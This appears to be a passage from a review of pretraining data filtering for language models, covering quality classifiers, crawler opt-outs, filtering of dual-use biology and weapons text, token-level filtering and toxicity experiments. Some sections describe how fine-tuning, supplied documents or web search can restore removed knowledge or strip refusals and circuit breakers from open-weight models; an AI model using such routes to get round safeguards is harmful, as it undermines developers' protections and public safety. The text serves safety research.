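Quality filters work as soft whitelists, since they admit any page that resembles approved text, whatever site it comes from. The one that OpenAI used for GPT-3 is a classifier that learned to distinguish approved text from a random sample of the web. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They used 240 million words of approved text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of books, and 240 million from Common Crawl. The classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights in a document to get a total s, and converts it into a probability:

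P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The rebuilt filter distinguished the two kinds of text with 92 percent accuracy. To see whose writing it scored highest, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places. Each effect was small. Average scores were 1 percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, though the gap between a rich city district and a poor rural one could still be large.

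Subject matter affected scores more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The filter therefore gave higher scores to writing that resembled professional news, and students at well-funded schools may have had more help producing it.

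The same filter's scores did not reflect truth or literary merit. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from sites rated unreliable. For essays from an English examination, the set question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

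The FineWeb-Edu corpus was selected using a language model's ratings rather than resemblance to approved sources. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value to schoolchildren. They trained a smaller classifier on these ratings, used it to score all of FineWeb, and kept pages with a score of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 8 percent of the original. The filtering raised the scores of models with 1.7 billion parameters from 46 to 57 percent on ARC and from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Developers still use the corpus, including for the model in *EngGPT2* (2026).

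These gains are much larger than any from the whitelists of sources, but the classifier favours pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse than one trained on FineWeb at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. A filter that selects for textbook style can thus have some of the same side effects as a list of banned words.

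### Lists that site owners and courts draw up

Site owners can also keep their text out of training by placing a file called robots.txt on their site that names crawlers and the pages they may not copy. Compliance is voluntary, but research from 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. Some newspapers use it as a whitelist of companies. Le Monde and the Washington Post, for instance, have licensing agreements with OpenAI and admit its crawlers but not those of its competitors.

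Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6 percent completely blocked GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2 percent blocked GPTBot. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, while robots.txt fully blocked only 5 percent.

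The news sites that opt out are mostly the reliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up 3,668 outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates the press. GPTBot was disallowed by 55.4 percent of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4 percent of those rated mixed and 3.7 percent of those rated low. Outlets rated high supplied 0.46 percent of the tokens in FineWeb's text from 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025. This decline coincided with the spread of opt-outs, but that doesn't prove that opt-outs caused it. The share of FineWeb with high enough educational quality for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since then.

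A robots.txt file affects only later crawls, so older snapshots still contain pages whose owners have since opted out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of honouring opt-outs retroactively. They dropped every document in the FineWeb-Edu dataset whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, removing 8 percent of the tokens, then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the full and the reduced text. The average score on general knowledge was 42.5 with the full text and 42.8 with the reduced text, a difference too small to be meaningful. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6.

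The models lost some ability to handle facts from tables and lists and to resist deliberately misleading claims. Excluding major publishers also reduced their medical knowledge. General knowledge probably held up because other sites repeat the same facts, and sometimes the same text. Before filtering, 0.354 percent of documents shared a passage of at least 50 words or word fragments with the New York Times, and afterwards 0.267 percent still did. Many of these were republished articles. An opt-out therefore removes a publisher's own site from the corpus but leaves many copies of its articles.

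The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, adds a blacklist based on official decisions. Its signatories commit to obeying robots.txt and to keeping their crawlers away from sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. This test is clearer than developers' own guesses about piracy, but it covers only sites that courts or authorities have already identified. Like opt-outs, it misses pirated books that turn up on ordinary sites.

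### Lists for live search

A chatbot that searches the web can use a much stricter whitelist than a training corpus, because it needs only a few good pages for each question. Developers can give Anthropic's search tool a list of either allowed or blocked domains, and OpenAI's tool also accepts allowed domains. A law firm could restrict its assistant to court and government sites without affecting the model's command of English. The assistant would then find nothing on questions those sites do not cover, and it might answer from what it learned in training instead.

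Blocking known bad sites is the more practical choice for a general chatbot. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary questions, because NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread. A blacklist could keep the network's pages out of search results, but someone would have to add each new domain. The blacklist would also have no effect on claims the model had learned in training or found on another site.

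Blocking bad sites works better if good ones remain available. Site owners are more willing to let chatbots fetch a page for a user than to let developers train on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5 percent of the top million sites blocked OpenAI's crawler for user requests, while 10.6 percent blocked GPTBot, its crawler for training data. Live search can therefore recover some of the reliable news that opt-outs remove from training.

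### What approved sources can still contain

Wikipedia is on almost every whitelist, but its editors are disproportionately male and urban, which affects what they cover. Gururangan and colleagues report that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in the English edition are American presidents, two are figures from Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. A blacklist of websites would not correct this, but the open web offers perspectives that are absent from training data drawn mainly from Wikipedia.

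Selecting texts by copyright status brings in old books and the prejudices in them. Arnett and colleagues had Llama label passages from Common Corpus, and it generally found some degree of each kind of prejudice in fewer than 5 percent of them. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, even that share can amount to billions of words, which is why a whitelist of respectable libraries needed a toxicity classifier.

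Kandpal and colleagues also ran toxicity classifiers on many of their 30 approved sources, and removed email addresses and telephone numbers from most of them. Choosing sources therefore reduces the work of filtering without replacing it. It is the better method for establishing who owns a text or who vouches for it, since this is seldom clear from the text itself. But it is a poor way to keep out dangerous knowledge, because reputable sources may contain the most useful instructions. The Common Pile includes 3.8 million biomedical articles from PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. Their licences permit anyone to train on them, whether they describe a vaccine or how a virus becomes more contagious.

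## Does a model trained without dangerous text lack dangerous knowledge?

Reputable sources contain dangerous biology along with the rest of science, so a developer who wants to keep it out of the training data has to filter by topic. Developers hope that a model can't reveal what it never learned. Such filtering matters most for open-weight models, which users can run without live filters. Anyone who downloads one can also undo its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of texts). Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it.

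The published experiments use harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, mostly dual-use biology and ordinary medicine. In these experiments, filtering removes much of what a model would otherwise know about a topic and makes it harder to teach the model that topic later. But a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt.

### A word list for dangerous biology

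The most detailed experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a public benchmark whose biology part has 1,273 questions, each with four possible answers, on subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and the history of biological weapons. One question is which viral vector, a tool for carrying genes into cells, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Such knowledge is harmless in itself, but it serves as a proxy for knowledge considered too dangerous to publish in a test.

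The makers of WMDP had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects. The researchers set aside 15,231 of them for building the filter, and used Meta's Llama 3.3 to pick out scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then used Llama to classify whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They also looked for the terms in papers on general biology, and kept only terms with at least 40 percent of their occurrences in the risk-related papers. This left 6,178 terms.

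Many of them are everyday medical terms. A random sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". A program searched 410 million web documents for the terms and kept the 91.58 percent that contained fewer than two. The strong version of the filter deleted the other 8.42 percent, about 35 million documents. In the weak version, a classifier checked those documents and put back the ones it labeled safe.

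On two test sets, the word list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 58 percent of the documents it flagged in one set and 44 percent in the other were relevant. That share is probably much lower on the web, where relevant documents are rarer. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents. If the classifier was right, about eight of every nine documents that the list alone deleted were harmless. For most of their experiments, the researchers set the threshold at about 0.01, which also removed documents with low scores, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing relevant text.

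Building the two-stage filter, including labelling examples with Llama, and running it on all the training text added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train one model. Most documents never reached the classifier, so a larger corpus would not make the method impractical.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and practice questions. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated a little of the text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

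The correct answers to WMDP's biology questions can often be guessed from the answer choices alone. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the answers. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also tested the models being studied in a second format, which never shows the four answers together. The model calculates how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

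The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
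| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but in multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Part of this gap may come from shortcuts that the three other models had not found, and part may be real knowledge picked up from general biology or from documents that the filter missed.

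The filtered models might also have scored lower because their training data contained fewer test questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions, so a lack of training on test questions does not explain the difference in their scores.

Teaching the models falsehoods had no clear benefit over filtering. The researchers had Claude rewrite the biology papers with wrong information and mixed them into the final phase of training. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the false papers often raised its score. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

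### Whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Refusal training and similar methods tend to hide knowledge that remains in the model. Before *Deep Ignorance*, researchers could usually undo these methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). The filtered models in that study resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subjects, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training methods in the comparison withstood.

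One of those methods was circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of an unwanted topic. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same training. This is a practical advantage of filtering, because companies often fine-tune open-weight models for legitimate reasons and could accidentally remove a safeguard.

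The researchers call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount". Their test took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, and someone with the skills and equipment to run 100 steps could run thousands. They argue that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. Producing WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need, and other attacks might work better than the ones they tried.

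The cause of the resistance is also disputed. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the missing information may not be the only reason these particular models recover so slowly. If so, another developer could filter a corpus just as thoroughly and get a less resistant model.

### Why a drop of 2.9 points is called 33 percent

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried filtering a wider range of material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring a document for harmfulness:

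- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, classified the document.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, judged it against written rules.
- A model fine-tuned on weapons text predicted the document, and the filter flagged it if this model did much better than an ordinary one.
- A model with weapons text in its prompt made the same comparison without fine-tuning.
- FastText, a far cheaper classifier, scored the document by its words and pairs of words.
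- A program searched for names on a list of sensitive terms and measured how densely they occurred.

The last method, string matching, was the cheapest, and measuring density kept it from penalising long documents.

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. They report results for a "medium" size without giving the number of parameters. On WMDP's questions, the filter they chose reduced accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction because it subtracts the 25 percent that a model would get by guessing:

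share of the advantage over guessing that remains = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost one third of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. If we assume for simplicity that a model either knows an answer or guesses with a one-in-four chance of being right, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7 percent means it knows 11.6 percent of the answers, and the filtered model's score of 30.8 percent means it knows 7.7 percent. The filtered model therefore also knows one third fewer answers, although it gives only about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

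The calculation is fair, but it makes a small and uncertain difference look large. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, which is large relative to a difference of 2.9. The unfiltered model also knew very little, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model that knows most of the answers. By the same formula, the three filtered models in the earlier table lost between 42 and 50 percent of their advantage in multiple choice, and nearly all of it when the answers were scored separately. The two experiments used different models and questions, so these percentages can't be used to rank the filters.

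### Why the best classifier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used Claude to write some. For harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For harmful ones, a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. The researchers gave every method except the name search an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, scored highest at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

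Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the researchers used the small classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The combined filter failed, since a model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter at all. The small classifier alone reduced the score.

The most likely reason is that the test documents did not resemble the corpus. They were tidy answers to exam questions in one model's style, whereas a web crawl also contains forum threads, old manuals and fragments of papers. A classifier that is nearly perfect on exam answers can still do poorly on a web crawl. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in a written rule, and that the small model learned distinctions from its labelled examples that the rule missed. They did not test either explanation.

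Adding the list of names to the small classifier did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already flagged most documents containing those names. The researchers therefore used the small classifier alone. At the threshold they chose, the filtered model was not significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced knowledge of chemistry and biology.

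### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In the medical experiments introduced in the first section, Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering single tokens keeps more of the useful text than filtering whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

A token filter needs a label for every token, and the right label depends on the surrounding words. "Virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and in "insert the catheter" the filter should remove all three words. To obtain labels, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that had weaker activity. Labelling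 the whole corpus this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to imitate the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.89.

They then varied the share of text removed between 3 and 50 percent, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

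The main result is an estimate of how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as badly as a filtered one. For the model with 1.8 billion parameters, the figure was about one thirtieth of the computing power actually used in training with document filtering. With token removal, which replaces medical tokens with placeholders, it was less than one seven-thousandth. Loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens readable, gave weaker protection against later fine-tuning.

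The 7,000-fold figure describes how far training was set back, not how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge. It probably also depends on extending a trend line beyond the models the researchers trained. They scaled compute with the square of the number of parameters, and their largest model needed only about 900 times as much as their smallest.

The effect was also large in other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one filtered model answered that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". The filtered models' scores did not fall in subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology.

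A model would be safer if it refused questions about a dangerous subject instead of answering them like this, so the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to refuse questions about infectious diseases but attempt those about neurology.

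Even a good classifier mislabels some text. When the researchers deliberately added wrong labels, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold compensated for poor labels, but it removed more useful text and worked best with larger models.

A classifier also looks for tokens about medicine, and these are not always the ones from which a model learns medicine. *Bergson* (2026) introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training text. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on biology papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its score on WMDP. Repeating the training without the most influential 10 percent of tokens raised the model's error on the test 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10 percent. Much of what the model learned therefore came from a small part of the text, which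 supports the case for filtering tokens, provided a developer can find the right ones in a corpus of trillions.

### Training a model against a topic

Removing text about a topic leaves the model untrained on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer can do better by also training the model to be bad at the topic. They removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20 percent of the text, and set aside the most medical quarter of those documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which adjust the parameters to make the next word more probable, they took one reversed step on the set-aside documents to make the next word less probable.

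They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained without any filter. The table gives how many million tokens this took. Unlearning is a method applied after pretraining to scramble the model's handling of medical text. Here they used it in addition to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
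|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression required 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with every increase in size. General knowledge declined only slightly. Biology declined more than other subjects, though at the largest size it declined less than under token filtering. But after longer fine-tuning, the model with token filtering and the one with suppression were about equally good at medical questions.

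All these defences failed quickly in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01 percent of what the largest model had read in pretraining, and document filtering alone failed after 100,000. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had withstood 305 million. The experiments used different models and subjects, but much of the contrast probably comes from what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common phrases, but to answer a question about virology it needs a particular fact. So 100,000 tokens may not be enough to restore a model's expertise, and filtering that withstood 305 million tokens by one measure may fail sooner by another.

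Suppression also makes classification errors more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes a biology paper, the model misses one source, but if the paper then goes into the suppression set, training also worsens the model's grasp of its contents. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What legitimate users lose

Vaccine developers, doctors and people planning an attack can all use the same knowledge of viruses, and a filter removes it for all of them. The tests for side effects may underestimate this loss. *Deep Ignorance* reports no observed damage to unrelated abilities, but its measure of harmless biology covers only high school and college questions. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics, where a virologist would notice the loss most, because these subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted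 to remove.

The general scores should also be read with some caution. The model filtered with the word list alone scored 43.2 percent on MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 44.9 percent for the unfiltered model. The other two filtered models in the table have higher averages than the unfiltered one, but mostly because of a single test, which asks for the last word of a passage. That test is an unreliable measure of what filtering does, because scores on it also rose by 8 to 10 points when the unfiltered model and one filtered model were trained on multiple-choice questions.

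A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit the damage by offering two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved users. The developer wouldn't have to train the complete model from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in training and further training on the missing text would be fairly efficient, though still expensive for an outsider. The company could instead keep one filtered model and let it read a database of the missing material when it answers approved users.

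Neither option works for an open-weight model, since the developer can't control who uses it. A hospital that downloads the filtered version gets the same gaps in knowledge as everyone else, and anything the developer releases to fill them is also available to everyone. The developer has to decide once, for all users, whether the protection is worth the lost knowledge. Bengio and colleagues warn that removing harmful examples may also affect beneficial capabilities.

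### When the model can look things up

A database can restore knowledge to approved users because filtering does not stop a model from understanding what it reads. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered one.

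Circuit breaking did better here, because models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. The two methods complement each other, since filtering resists fine-tuning and circuit breaking resists supplied information. But no model resisted both when they were used together.

This limit matters more now that models can search the web. A user no longer has to find the missing paper and paste it in, because the model may fetch it without being told which paper to look for. An operator can block websites or check answers, but someone running an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool.

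*Deep Ignorance* offers a partial reply: the model adds little if a person could find the same information with the search tool alone. This is convincing for a single fact stated in an abstract. It is weaker when the task is to find twenty papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a beginner, which current models do well. The test with 1,000 questions did not measure that kind of help. Each question required only an answer from one short passage, and the models had not been trained as chatbots or agents.

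Filtering should therefore be most useful for knowledge that is hard to find by searching, such as details scattered through many old documents that a model would otherwise have absorbed in pretraining. It does little for well-known facts, and its benefit may shrink even for obscure ones as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter or that it finds online. In their own experiments, filtering instead became more effective as models grew, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. They also note that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at greater length, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to notice what the model was attempting.

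### What developers report doing

Most leading developers now say that they filter pretraining text for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. They disclose little else. *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025, reviewed statements by companies including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the result. Anthropic's experiment is more informative than most of these statements, but it doesn't establish which filter, if any, the company uses for the models it sells.

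Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI applied some of the available protective techniques for open-weight models to gpt-oss, released in August 2025. OpenAI also fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes as a test and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. Without details of the filtering, outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to that result.

Developers of specialised biological models are more specific about what they exclude. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The unwanted material comes from databases that already identify the organism, so a developer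 can remove whole categories without judging the meaning of each entry.

No such labels exist for ordinary prose, and a small developer may lack the expertise to build its own filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared pretraining filters for weapons-relevant content among its priorities. It also calls for methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from open models, and for tests of whether retraining can bring that knowledge back.

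Not every large open-weight model is trained on data filtered for dangerous topics. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Reflection removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the corpus, but left filters for specific harms to future models. To keep the model from helping with weapons, Reflection relies mainly on refusals taught in post-training, which anyone who downloads the model can try to remove.

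## Does removing bad examples make a model behave better?

Developers filter out virology so that a model cannot answer certain questions, but they filter out abuse so that it behaves well. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and it may need to have read insults to recognise one or to refuse to write one. Experiments since 2021 show that removing toxic text makes a model produce less of it but also weakens its other abilities somewhat. In more recent experiments, adding examples of good behaviour, or rewriting harmful text with an explanation, worked better than deletion alone.

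### Early experiments with toxic text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, which its makers had already cleaned with the word list. For some models, they also removed every document that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22 percent of the documents. They then gave each model the openings of web texts and generated 25 continuations of each opening. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as probably toxic. For two of the rows, they also used a separate classifier to check up to four drafts of each continuation and pick an acceptable one, or the least toxic if none was acceptable.

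| Training text | Output filter | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | No | 87% | 44% |
| Least toxic 22% of C4 | No | 41% | 17% |
| All of C4 | Yes | 31% | 5% |
| Least toxic 22% of C4 | Yes | 8% | 1% |

Checking the output of an ordinary model thus worked better than throwing away 78 percent of the corpus, though doing both worked best. The strict corpus filter also left the model predicting text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the error by 7 percent on the least toxic documents and by 34 percent on the most toxic ones. It also made the model less useful for detecting abuse, as the F1 score of a classifier that used the model's internal activity fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

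Filtering hurt the model's predictions about some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Filtering also hurt predictions of tweets in African American English more than those in White-aligned English, although the model was already worse at the former. Human readers judged most of the continuations from strongly detoxified models that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored as probably toxic, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay", so lowering the scores further might only have removed more mentions of gay people.

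Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they applied detoxification methods to GPT-2 after it had been trained. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

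Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all the methods relied on, because these comments have the same biases that distort toxicity classifiers. If this is right, better labels would reduce the harm to minority dialects, but they would not necessarily help a model recognise abuse that was not in its training data.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested that problem more directly. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its word-list filter, instead filtering the text by Perspective's toxicity scores at several thresholds. They then fine-tuned each model to detect toxic text and to answer questions. The heaviest filter, which kept 61 percent of the text, led to the least toxic output but the worst detection, and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 percent on average. The opposite filter, which removed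 the 8 percent of text with the lowest toxicity scores, led to the best detection and raised question-answering scores by 1.7 percent.

The effect of a filter depends on what it removes as well as how much. Longpre and colleagues note that heavily filtered models may do worse partly because they have less text to learn from. But a quality filter that removed 27 percent of the text raised question-answering scores by 1.2 percent, while a toxicity filter that removed 24 percent lowered them by 2.0 percent.

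Models trained on filtered text might also score lower because the benchmarks contain offensive text. Ngo and colleagues removed every example with a blacklisted word from two benchmarks, but a model trained on text filtered with the same kind of list still did worse than one trained on unfiltered text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also help developers suppress it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points.

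To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of one small part of a model. When 4chan made up 25 percent of a model's training data, the probes were on average only about one point more accurate than when the data contained no 4chan text. But more parts of the model had highly accurate probes, and those parts matter for steering. The researchers steered each model by finding the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, then shifting the activity the other way in 30 parts while the model wrote.

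The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction error means the model has lost more of its general language ability.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, clean | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
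| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it also predicted text better. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model needed medium steering to reach a toxicity of 14.3, while the clean model reached 13.3 with strong steering at nearly the same prediction error. When more than 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, steering became less effective, though the models were still less toxic than the clean one.

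The benefit also depended on the correction method. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought the clean model down to 38.9 and the 4chan model to 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left them almost equal, at 39.3 and 37.6. In a test with 200 prompts written to break the models' safeguards, strong steering reduced successful attacks to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

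The experiment is a good argument against assuming that the cleanest corpus produces the best-behaved chatbot. It is a weaker argument for training an open-weight model on 4chan data, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the steering and get the more toxic version. The finding also doesn't apply to every kind of filtering, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse health questions better than unfiltered ones. Unlike medical text, abuse can consist entirely of familiar words.

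### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked for a way to keep harmful text in the corpus without teaching the model to imitate it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Scoring: a language model rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these ratings. A second language model also rated the pages. Each page received the higher of the two scores, so that few harmful pages would slip through.
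2. Rewriting: Llama 3.1 rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context and explaining why the subject is sensitive. From a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, it produced a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. Refusals: from pages with scores of 4 or 5, a language model wrote dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful. The assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
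4. Moral lessons: Llama 3.1 turned these dialogues into articles about why the requests were harmful.
5. Labels: the researchers inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can discard the half of its candidate continuations that are most likely to lead to that token.

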